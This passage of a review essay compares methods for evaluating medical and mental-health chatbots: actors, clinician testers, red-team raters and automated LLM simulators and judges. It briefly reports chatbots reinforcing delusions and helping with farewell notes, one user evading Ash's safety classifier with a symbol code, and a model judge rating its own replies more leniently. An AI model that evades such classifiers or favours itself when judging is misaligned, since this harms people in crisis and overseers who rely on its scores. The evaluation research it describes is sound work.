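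The team compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same rule. An actor played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each group. Twenty physicians supervised, and another 19 served as independent judges. The median experience was 12 years for both supervisors and judges.

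The actors' packs told them to raise concerns and ask about the diagnosis, although the study team had told them not to expect one. In one chat, the actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, and g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities. Some real patients would ask the same thing, but actors can put similar pressure on every doctor in the study.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
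|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First diagnosis correct, according to an automated grader | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Judges rated the overall result favorably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of how well the clinicians normally work. The clinicians had no training in the procedure. Medical students often learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go, so having to withhold the diagnosis may have disrupted the physicians' reasoning.

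The figures for medical advice also depend on one judge per consultation. The gap between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is one consultation out of 60. While developing the system, the team had three people label 1,309 dialogue turns for medical advice, and they agreed 80 percent of the time. A second judge could therefore easily have reversed the order of those two groups. A transcript allows several judges to rate the same consultation, as Tu and colleagues had them do, but the study team still has to recruit them.

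This study provides better evidence on independence than the original one. The supervisors edited the notes and believed that about 40 percent of the sections had a clinically significant reason for editing. Independent judges scored the notes before and after the edits and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. For g-AMIE's cases, the edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. If Vedadi and colleagues had relied on the supervisors' opinion of their own edits, they would probably have concluded that supervision improved the advice.

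However, the judges may have missed some of what the supervisors' edits accomplished. Vedadi and colleagues report that the supervisors edited for several readers, including the patient, the next clinician and billing staff. The judges may have pictured a different reader. The supervisors also corrected invented facts and often directed patients to more urgent care, changes that the rubric did not capture well. The judges' verdict is most convincing on the diagnosis, where they had a reference answer.

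Keeping judges out of the conversation does not make an evaluation independent of the developer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded all three AMIE studies, and its employees designed the rubrics and chose the cases.

### How much expert time the split saves

The three studies spared specialists from acting, but they still needed many clinicians.

| Study | Scenarios | Conversations | Clinicians compared with AMIE | Supervisors | Judges |
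|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 159 | 318 | 20 | None | 33 |
| Palepu and colleagues | 100 | 600 | 21 | None | 10 |
| Vedadi and colleagues | 60 | 180 | 40 | 20 | 19 |

Using separate actors saved specialists' time in the study by Tu and colleagues. The actors spent at most 106 hours on 318 chats of up to 20 minutes each. If three specialists had each played every patient, they would have spent up to 318 hours between them in conversation before scoring anything, and the primary care physicians would have had to hold three times as many consultations.

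Using separate actors saved less clinical time overall, because the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. Three specialists rated each consultation on 32 items, producing more than 30,000 ratings. Vedadi and colleagues needed 79 clinicians for 60 scenarios, not counting the actors.

### Testers and assessors at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used a similar division of labor outside medicine. Its program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) began with a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, NIST, November 2025). The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. The spoilers were a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information.

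NIST tested the applications by sending them fixed lists of prompts, asking "red teamers" to make them break their rules, and asking "field testers" to use them as they normally would. The red teamers and field testers filled in a questionnaire after each task. Seven other people then annotated the 508 dialogues. NIST called them "trained assessors" in its plans for the program and "professional assessors" in its overview. Spotting a spoiler doesn't require a credential like a medical license, so their advantage over the testers was mainly that they were trained and hadn't taken part in the dialogues.

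The field testers asked about series they wanted to watch and meals they wanted to cook, rather than playing a role. This made the conversations more natural but left the assessors without a scenario pack. In the uncalibrated annotations, assessors decided 185 times that an application had broken its rules, decided 445 times that it had not, and could not tell 111 times. One likely reason for the uncertainty is that whether something is a spoiler depends on how much of the series the tester has already seen, which an assessor knows only if the tester mentioned it.

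NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. It published these examples.

| Application and task | Type of test | Assessors' score | Testers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 |
| A, travel | Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 |
| B, television | Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meals | Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 |
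| C, meals | Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps between their scores show only roughly how far they disagreed. The red teamers had a reason to exaggerate, because their job was to break the applications and the questionnaire asked how many of their attacks had succeeded. Yet for all three applications, their answers to that question produced a lower risk score than the assessors' decisions about whether rules had been broken. The red teamers don't seem to have inflated their success, and they may have overlooked some of it.

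Only Application B scored worse with the field testers than with the assessors. The testers' answers about spoilers gave it a risk score of 0, the best possible, but their answers on how helpful, complete and satisfying its information was each came to 5.00, the middle of the scale. One possible reason is that an application can avoid every spoiler by telling people very little, and testers who wanted to know about the series would notice that. NIST's combined field-testing score for Application B is 4.29, the average of the assessors' 3.58 and the testers' 5.00.

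## The case for judgment by the person in the conversation

The argument for letting participants score their own conversations is that only they can know some qualities of the conversation, while anyone reading the transcript has to guess at them. For example, NIST's assessors could check a dialogue about a television series for spoilers, but only the tester knew whether the answers were useful.

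### What the participant knows

Feeling heard is the clearest example. If a system tells two people that it understands how worried they must be, one might feel comforted and the other dismissed. A judge can decide whether the sentence was appropriate, but has no better evidence of how the second person felt than that person's own report.

Similarly, a user may feel pressured into accepting an offer they opened the chat intending to turn down. The transcript reads as a polite exchange and a free decision. Only the user knows what they meant to do and at which message refusing began to feel awkward.

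Being misled is more complicated, because people who believe something false don't know it is false. If the delivery driver finishes his chat thinking his chest pain can wait a week, only he can report that belief, but it takes a physician to recognize that it is dangerous. Participants therefore have authority over what they felt, intended and came to believe, but no special authority over whether the system was right.

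An expert who plays the user can judge the system both as a professional and as someone who experienced the conversation, and knows the purpose of every question. *Polaris* (2024), a technical report by the medical AI company Hippocratic AI, describes tests in which simulated patients deliberately mispronounced drug names or answered a question about blood pressure with a blood glucose reading. An expert who plants such an error knows the right answer and can tell at once whether the system caught the error. A separate judge can learn about planned tests from a scenario pack, but not about those the expert improvises, such as asking a harder question after a vague reply.

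### Participants' and outsiders' ratings in dialogue research

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared four language models on five tasks, using ratings from users and, for some tasks, from outsiders. The models date from the GPT-3 era, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but the differences between users' and outsiders' ratings are still instructive.

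In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected model-written summaries. They gave OpenAI's TextDavinci the highest score for helpfulness. They also changed its summaries least, by about 12 words on average, compared with 16 for the smaller TextBabbage. Another 18 workers, who only read summaries, preferred TextBabbage and judged 89 percent of its summaries consistent with the source document, compared with 65 percent of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had mostly copied long passages from the document, which made its summaries accurate but apparently hard to improve by editing. The users' opinion is believable here because their edits support it.

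The crossword task is evidence against relying on users. Lee and colleagues had 350 people work on puzzles for half an hour with a model to help them. Users found TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but checking their solutions against the answer key showed that it significantly improved their accuracy on only one, and that its users did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

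Researchers have compared the two kinds of rating for longer in spoken dialogue systems, such as automated bus information lines. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) describes advantages and drawbacks of both. Experts' ratings are much easier to collect, and in tests with 38 users they correlated at 0.66 with the users' satisfaction. That is fairly close, but it leaves more than half of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

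"Expert" raters in this field can also have modest qualifications. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues report that three advanced computer science students rated one collection of calls, and that they could listen to the recordings as well as read the text. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

More recently, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied which qualities outsiders can judge. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, they had crowd workers read 200 conversations about films and rate 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. Reliability here means the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between conversations.

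| Quality | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The formula for examination stations implies that a study would need about 13 raters for rapport and 16 for humanness to match what five achieve for accuracy. Many of the other ratings also rose and fell together, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a strong halo effect. These results support the first half of the case for participants, that outsiders struggle to judge the social side of a conversation, but not the second half, because Müller and colleagues did not compare the outsiders with the people who had held the conversations. The conversations were also between two humans.

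*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) starts from participants' own judgments. Eleven adults held 200 conversations with language models, then recorded, turn by turn, what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do. Eleven language models read the conversations and tried to predict these answers. All of them were better at predicting what participants thought the model had done (at least 83 percent correct) than what participants had wanted it to do (77 to 83 percent correct).

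Predicting which reply the participant would prefer was harder still. Participants ranked the original reply, a revised one and one they had written themselves. The best model predicted the preferred reply in 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and five of the 11 models produced rankings that were slightly negatively correlated with the participants'. Human judges might do better, but the results suggest that an outsider can describe a reply fairly well without knowing whether the participant welcomed it.

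Seeing the person's face may not be enough to judge their reaction either. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people talked with a robot controlled by a language model, which received their words and photographs of their faces. One person's rating of strangeness rose from 2 to 5 over four turns, while the model's stayed at 2. This is only an illustration, since the study had so few participants.

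Participants can also be poor judges of what a system did. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, one deliberately lacking empathy. Some participants rated that version the most empathetic, but when a language model scored 237 of the conversations, it scored significantly lower than the others on all three measures of empathy. Those participants were probably wrong about how much empathy the chatbot expressed, though they may have been right about whether they felt understood, since some people like a blunt coach. Evaluators should therefore use questionnaires to ask participants about their own experience, and leave descriptions of the system to someone with the transcript.

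### Clinicians who play patients and grade the calls

Hippocratic AI has used experts in both roles on a very large scale. Its voice system, Polaris, calls patients to check on their recovery, review their medicines or prepare them for a procedure, but does not diagnose them.

For the first test, the company recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, who made over 3,475 calls. Each studied a patient's background, played the patient and added details from their own clinical experience. Afterwards they filled in a survey and could flag errors. The company's clinical team reviewed every flagged call. Sixty of the nurses, chosen at random, also played patients in calls with human nurses who had the same information and goals. *Polaris* reports these scores, among others.

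| Survey question | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to you | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Cared about you | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Made you comfortable confiding | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Got to know you as a person | 58% | 78% | 75% |
| Was as effective as a nurse | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| Gave no incorrect advice | 81% | 97% | 96% |

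The company averages the first four questions into a score for bedside manner, on which Polaris scored 86 percent and the human nurses 83. Polaris's lead comes entirely from the question about getting to know the patient. On the other three, the human nurses averaged 91 percent and Polaris 89. The human nurses scored only 87 percent for being as effective as a nurse, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the two than for measuring the quality of either.

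The company excluded anyone whose first conversations were shorter than 20 turns, or about four minutes. This removes careless testers, but it may also remove people who disliked the system so much that they hung up, which is relevant evidence in a test of how patients experience a call.

The later tests were much bigger. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports 307,038 calls by 6,234 nurses and physicians, or about 49 calls each. The person playing the patient flagged possible errors, nurses at the company checked the flags, and physicians settled the difficult ones. The rate of correct advice rose from about 80 percent before the first release to 99.38 percent for the third version. By August 2026, Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reported totals of more than 7,700 clinicians and 775,000 test calls.

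So many calls can expose rare errors. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 calls would probably not appear in a study of 159 conversations, but it would happen about 30 times in 307,000. The clinician on the call still has to notice it, though. In the process Bhimani describes, the reviewers received only flagged calls, so they could dismiss false alarms but could not find errors that the callers had missed. If callers noticed half the errors, the true error rate would be twice the reported one. Sending a random sample of unflagged calls to a second clinician would show how many errors the callers missed.

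*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes two further checks at the company. Staff review transcripts and incident reports for rare errors, and automated raters score every call. But the company trained those raters on the clinicians' labels, so they may have learned to overlook the same things the clinicians did.

Hippocratic AI was testing its own product, and Bhimani is its co-founder and chief medical officer. Its figures also vary between publications. The first version's rate of correct advice is about 97 percent in the 2024 and 2025 reports but 93 percent in the one by Mukherjee and colleagues. They also compare 99.9 percent for the fourth version with 81.16 percent for human clinicians. The human figure and its breakdown by severity of harm are identical to those from the 2024 calls that 60 nurses graded, whereas the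 figure for the fourth version comes from an audit of calls with real patients. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the system gives safer advice than a nurse.

The tests are stronger evidence that thousands of clinicians can play patients and grade the calls, and that their reports help a company find faults. Even Hippocratic AI didn't always use this method. When it tested whether Polaris could work out which drug a patient meant, some nurses played the patients and a separate team of nurses judged the results.

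### Agreement in Anthropic's red-teaming study

Red teamers know better than anyone else what they were trying to achieve. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowd workers to red-team Anthropic's models. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 of the conversations, three other people read the transcript and rated the worker's success on the same scale.

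Ganguli and colleagues found low agreement among all four raters, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. They call this poor to fair agreement.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the testers' ratings differed from the reviewers'. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the tester. If agreement averaged 0.55 among the pairs of reviewers and 0.49 across all six pairs, then it averaged about 0.43 between a tester and a reviewer. This assumes that testers and reviewers counted a similar share of attempts as successes. The testers did judge somewhat differently, but most of the disagreement would have remained if they had never rated their own attempts.

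Kappa would fall just as much if testers had underrated their own success as if they had overrated it, so the lower figure doesn't show that they overrated it. Nor does it show whether the testers or the reviewers were right. A reviewer may have missed what the tester was trying to do, or the tester may have counted a harmless reply as a success. Ganguli and colleagues had testers write a short description of their plan before each conversation. Giving judges such a note would share part of what only the tester knows, with very little extra work.

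Some of the conversations also depended on specialist knowledge, and the researchers did not know whether the crowd workers had it. Someone without that knowledge may know what they were trying to get out of a system but be unable to tell whether they got it. This is a reason to use experts, but it applies equally to testers and reviewers.

### The main objections

Testers who steer a conversation are partly grading their own work, but steering is also the main advantage of having an expert in the conversation, because a good examiner follows up a doubtful answer. Steering becomes unfair when testers treat two systems differently. A randomized crossover and checking the transcripts against the scenario pack both limit this. When nurses add details of their own, as Hippocratic AI's did, each call is more lifelike but harder to compare with others.

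Testers may also have a stake in the result. A red teamer wants to succeed, and a nurse may not want a machine to do well at nursing. Pay can matter too. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their testers per set of five conversations, and some testers produced quick, repetitive attempts. But separate judges can also have interests. The nurses who reviewed Hippocratic AI's flagged calls worked for the company.

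Some later researchers have discarded self-ratings. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harmfulness of models' replies, and the researchers excluded each person's ratings of replies to their own prompts. Agreement was high, at 0.799 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, though it ranged from 0.534 to 0.818 depending on the model. Anthropic's figures were lower, but its reviewers also disagreed when the testers' ratings were left out, so the gap is not evidence that self-ratings caused the disagreement. Rating how harmful a reply is may also be easier than rating how far a whole conversation succeeded.

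Hippocratic AI's clinicians knew that they were talking to an AI, which could have made them harsher or more forgiving. Combined designs can avoid this by blinding the people who test and rate the AI. Anthropic's testers and the participants in Lubrano and colleagues' study did not know which model they had, and the patient-actors who rated AMIE did not know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician. Blinding is harder by telephone, where a synthetic voice may reveal the system. A study that compares two AI systems can solve that problem by using the same voice for both.

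The hardest objection to answer is that each conversation has only one participant, and nobody else can report how it felt. Other people can read the transcript and rate the advice, as Anthropic's reviewers rated success. But if a participant rates how the conversation felt as 2 out of 5, the study team cannot tell whether the system was cold or the participant rates strictly.

A study can avoid this problem when it compares systems rather than individual conversations. Suppose that ratings on a five-point scale typically differ from their average by one point. With 100 participants per system, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.14, so a half-point difference would be easy to detect. If each participant tries both systems, much of the difference between strict and generous raters also cancels out. Lee and colleagues recommend this where possible,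 although they mostly assigned each user to one model because testing four would have taken too long.

The calculation depends on having 100 different people. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of the 324 testers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, so their habits could have influenced the averages far more than those of the other testers. Adding participants also doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as believing a fluent wrong answer to a crossword clue.

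For questions with a correct answer, a study can use several judges instead. In its newer benchmark, Hippocratic AI has several nurses label each safety-critical case independently, and a senior clinician settles their disagreements.

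## The case for automating one or both roles

Hippocratic AI recruited thousands of clinicians to make its test calls. Few research teams could do that once, let alone for every new version of a system. Supporters of automation want experts to write the test and check that it works, while AI models hold the conversations, score them, or both.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) don't use people to play users in the suicide-risk test they describe in *VERA-MH*, because asking people to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions, is expensive and doesn't scale. They also argue that developers release new models so often that they need a test they can run on each one before its public release.

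An LLM judge saves clinicians from having to read every conversation in every test, but people still see some distressing material because someone has to check the scores. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians read an average of 45 simulated conversations each and had access to mental health support while doing so.

A model can also play the same user for every system under test. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, points out that researchers can't compare systems this way with real users, since no two of them have the same conversation. AMIE's actors also repeated their parts, but an actor remembers earlier conversations, while a model starts each one afresh. The model won't use the same words each time, so Belli and colleagues recommend running every case at least twice.

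### How an automated pipeline works

VERA-MH is a good example because its designers at Spring Health, a mental health company, have published the code, the cases and the rubric. In the May 2026 version, the cases are 100 personas, short descriptions of users that serve as a scenario pack. Clinicians decided that 30 percent should be at high risk of suicide, 30 percent at medium, 30 percent at low and 10 percent at none. The team then assigned other characteristics at random, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models wrote the biographies and suggested phrases for each user, and clinicians checked the results. The team left out race and withheld the personas' names from the simulator because models can fall back on stereotypes.

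Designers prompt the simulator to play the persona and specify how it should write. Early simulators produced several grammatically perfect paragraphs, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the designers added instructions to match the persona's language and tone. Some newer simulators work from more than a written description. The one in *SimAI* (2026) uses a network that links a patient's thoughts, emotions and behavior.

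The pipeline also needs a stopping rule. VERA-MH's conversations last at most 30 turns, and the simulator can end them sooner if more turns seem unlikely to add information. Many simulated users left early, apparently in frustration. The stopping rule can change the score, because a chatbot that would have asked about suicide on the twelfth turn gets no credit if the user leaves on the tenth. For the validation study, the researchers made every conversation end with a reply from the chatbot, so that it always had a chance to respond to a late disclosure.

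An LLM judge then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. Each question is about a possible fault, and the most serious faults come first. If the judge finds one, it rates the dimension "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", depending on the fault, and moves to the next dimension. It gives a rating of "best practice" only if it finds none of the faults. When no risk is present, it marks the dimension "not relevant".

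A rubric for the delivery driver with chest pain could work the same way. Its first question might be whether the system failed to ask about pain at rest, and a yes would determine the rating for history-taking.

In an earlier version, the judge received the whole rubric at once, so nobody could tell which criterion had decided its ratings. Belli and colleagues could have asked the judge to explain its ratings, but they doubt such explanations are trustworthy. Asking separate questions lets a developer see which fault lowered the chatbot's rating, but changing one answer can move a rating from best to worst.

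The recommended test has two conversations per persona and two judges per conversation. With five dimensions, that produces 2,000 ratings for each chatbot and costs an estimated total of about $220. The team reports the percentage of each rating on each dimension and doesn't combine them into a single score.

Before anyone relies on these percentages, experts have to score a sample of the conversations with the same rubric. If the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, the team has a case for letting it score the rest.

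### Testing VERA-MH's judge

The first automated judge agreed poorly with clinicians. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations, with at least three rating each one. The judge matched individual clinicians most often on how well the chatbot validated and collaborated with the user, at 60 percent, and least often on how well it probed the risk, at 41 percent. Many of the mismatches occurred because the judge was too lenient. In 143 comparisons, it chose "best practice" where the clinician saw a missed opportunity or a neutral response, almost as many as the 162 in which both chose "best practice".

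The clinicians' ratings were inconsistent too, so the team revised the rubric and trained the next group of raters. For the 2026 validation, language models playing ten personas held 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation on all five dimensions without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Four LLM judges used the same form. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

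| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Each LLM judge with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Clinicians and one LLM judge, treated as a fourth rater | 0.76 |
| The four LLM judges with one another | 0.78 |
| The same LLM judge, run five times | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The second row makes the judges look slightly better than they are, because the majority view of three clinicians varies less than the view of one. The third row is a fairer comparison. Adding the LLM judge to the clinicians hardly changed the level of agreement, so the LLM judge behaved much like another clinician.

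The LLM judges were less good at finding the worst conduct, missing 15 to 23 percent of the cases in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the clinicians overall but missed the most harm. GPT-5.2 missed the least, although it agreed with them less overall. A team that chose its judge by overall agreement would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at catching dangerous replies.

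Agreement also depended on which chatbot was being judged. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for conversations with the newer Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so the gap is probably not mainly due to GPT-4o judging its own style of reply. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, and practice ratings suggested that they were less consistent when a chatbot gave longer, more complicated replies. These differences between chatbots weaken the argument that a team can validate a judge once and then use it on every new release.

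All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the researchers gave them feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the judge. A good result for one rubric also does not carry over to others. Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found that LLM judges systematically scored replies higher than human experts did. The judges were reliable on how informative a reply was, less precise on empathy and sometimes unreliable on safety.

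### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

Transluce published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It covered 77 variants of models from American and Chinese developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Language models played 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them written as difficult edge cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant, and automated judges scored these for 14 behaviors.

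More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviors. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulators and judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymized data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Imperfect judges are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Even if a judge missed a fifth of the reinforcing replies from every model, the two ranges would still be far apart.

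Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and sometimes helped with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting" such distress. These cases are also the hardest to judge, because a novelist could make the same request.

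OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that outside evaluators normally test. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Transluce couldn't make this comparison for the older models, which are no longer available in the apps, so users at the time may have had a different experience.

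### The 810-conversation study

In another large study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Nour and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to play the users and another to score the chatbots' replies. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief or support for a risky action. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

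One prompt describes a person with mania who is excited about a sudden career change or a large financial bet. The simulator has to present the decision as obviously right and seek support for it without revealing that goal. The conversations last at most ten turns, and the judge then scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including whether it enabled risky actions or encouraged the user to depend on it.

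According to the University of Oxford, where Nour works, concerning behavior was widespread but significantly reduced in newer models. It often developed gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the thinking behind the user's problem. The university warns that the simulators deliberately pressured the chatbots, so the results don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

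The researchers then resumed conversations from the middle with one reply changed, which would be practically impossible with actors because they couldn't forget the first version. They found 518 conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored at least 7 for concern and replaced that reply with a safer one. They let both the original and the altered conversation continue and compared them. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 to 0.7 points lower in the altered version, a modest improvement on a ten-point scale, but one that came from changing a single message.

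One of the journal's reviewers objected that the study relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scoring. The editors also asked for validation by several experts, because the original version had relied mainly on one. Weilnhammer and colleagues say in the published review file that they responded by recruiting 27 doctors, who gave 491 ratings to 375 exchanges, each made up of one message from the simulated user and the chatbot's reply. The doctors' safety ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41.

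A judge can agree with individual doctors more closely than doctors agree with each other, though Weilnhammer and colleagues treat the agreement between doctors as the ceiling. One doctor's rating contains a lot of noise, which averaging across doctors reduces. A judge that perfectly reproduced the doctors' average opinion would correlate with individual doctors at about √0.41, or 0.64. The LLM judge therefore did about as well as another doctor would have, and a better judge is possible.

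The doctors also saw only single exchanges, so their ratings can't confirm that the judge detects harm that builds up over several turns, the study's main subject. Sixteen of the 27 didn't disclose a specialty, and nine of the other 11 worked in family or general medicine. Psychiatrists might have agreed more with one another, or less with the judge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both one of the nine chatbots and the judge of individual replies. Only two of its conversations contained a reply that qualified for the experiment with altered messages. It may have been safer than the other chatbots, but a reviewer noticed that Claude rated its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them. The researchers who validated VERA-MH recommend pooling several LLM judges and not letting a model be the only judge of itself.

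### AMIE and CRAFT-MD

Some teams automate only part of the work. Tu and colleagues used actors and specialists for their main results, but they also tested whether AMIE itself could replace the specialists as judge on four of the criteria. First they gave AMIE several dialogues with the scores people had assigned and asked it to explain each score. Then they gave it five of these dialogues, one for each point on the scale, along with its explanations, and asked it to rate a new dialogue.

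In each of the 159 scenarios, the median specialist score favored AMIE, favored the physician or was a tie. The scores AMIE gave predicted this result about as accurately as an individual specialist's scores did. The comparison was slightly unfair to AMIE, because each specialist's score had helped to set the median.

But a judge biased toward AMIE could also have done well, because the specialists generally preferred AMIE. Tu and colleagues compared the judge with random guessing, including guessing each result as often as it occurred, but didn't report how well a judge would do by always choosing AMIE. Suppose specialists preferred AMIE in 60 percent of cases and the physician in 10 percent, and called the rest ties. Guessing in those proportions would be right 46 percent of the time, and always choosing AMIE would be right 60 percent.

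Tu and colleagues mostly used automated scoring where an error would do less damage. AMIE's ratings helped them check whether its practice dialogues had improved after it criticized and revised them. Another model, Med-PaLM 2, checked only whether a listed diagnosis matched the correct one. Google's researchers later used automated scoring on 20 scenarios to choose between designs for a treatment-planning system, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). If the scoring favors a poor design, some effort is wasted, but the specialists' scores can still reveal the problem.

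CRAFT-MD, a test that researchers at Harvard and Stanford published in January 2025, automates both roles. An AI patient answers the system's questions, a second model grades the final diagnosis, and medical experts check the results. The researchers tested four models, which are now old, on 2,000 written cases from 12 specialties. All four did worse in conversation than on examination-style questions, often because they failed to ask about important parts of the patient's history.

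Harvard Medical School says CRAFT-MD can process 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of experts' time. Having experts evaluate every conversation would take about 650 hours, or nearly four minutes each. At that speed, experts can properly check only about 250 conversations in 16 hours, or 2.5 percent of the total. Even if they found no mistakes in a random sample of that size, the true error rate could be around 1 percent. That may be acceptable for grading diagnoses, but it would be worrying if the mistakes were missed suicide risks.

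### From simulated conversations to real ones

The main objection to automated pipelines is that a judge's ratings may match clinicians' ratings on simulated conversations but not on real ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether VERA-MH's results apply to real conversations. If a language model writes the user's messages, both the judge and the clinicians see only the kinds of distress that language models produce.

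Real users can be much harder to read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who invented a code for talking to Ash, a mental health chatbot. Shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colors showed how urgent they were. Once the user wrote only in this code, Ash's safety classifier wasn't triggered. A clinician writing personas would be unlikely to think of such a code.

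Risk is also much rarer in real use. Ninety percent of VERA-MH's personas have some risk of suicide, but clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An LLM judge flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Almost half of its flags were therefore wrong, even though it had flagged less than 1 percent of the harmless conversations. In a test where nine users in ten are at risk, the same error rate would produce very few false flags.

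One reply is to also audit real conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with 20,000. Their judge flagged 800, and the safety classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The random sample of 600 was a way to find out what the judge had missed, since the clinicians had reviewed only flagged conversations.

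The random sample gives some reassurance that the judge works on real conversations, but it contained only six positive cases, so the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54 percent. The judge also had an easier task than VERA-MH's, since it only had to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not rate how well the chatbot responded. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

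Defenders of automation can also point out that the same objection applies to the AMIE studies, because actors aren't real patients. But it applies to the conversations more than to the judges. Specialists have spent years with real patients, so the case for trusting their judgment doesn't depend on simulated ones. Until someone tests an LLM judge on real transcripts, there is little evidence beyond simulated conversations that its judgment is sound.

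Many evaluations only need to compare models, and a judge that is equally lenient toward two chatbots can still rank them correctly even if both scores are too high. But VERA-MH's judges agreed with clinicians much more closely about GPT-4o than about Gemini 3, so a team can't assume that a judge's errors will be equal across models.

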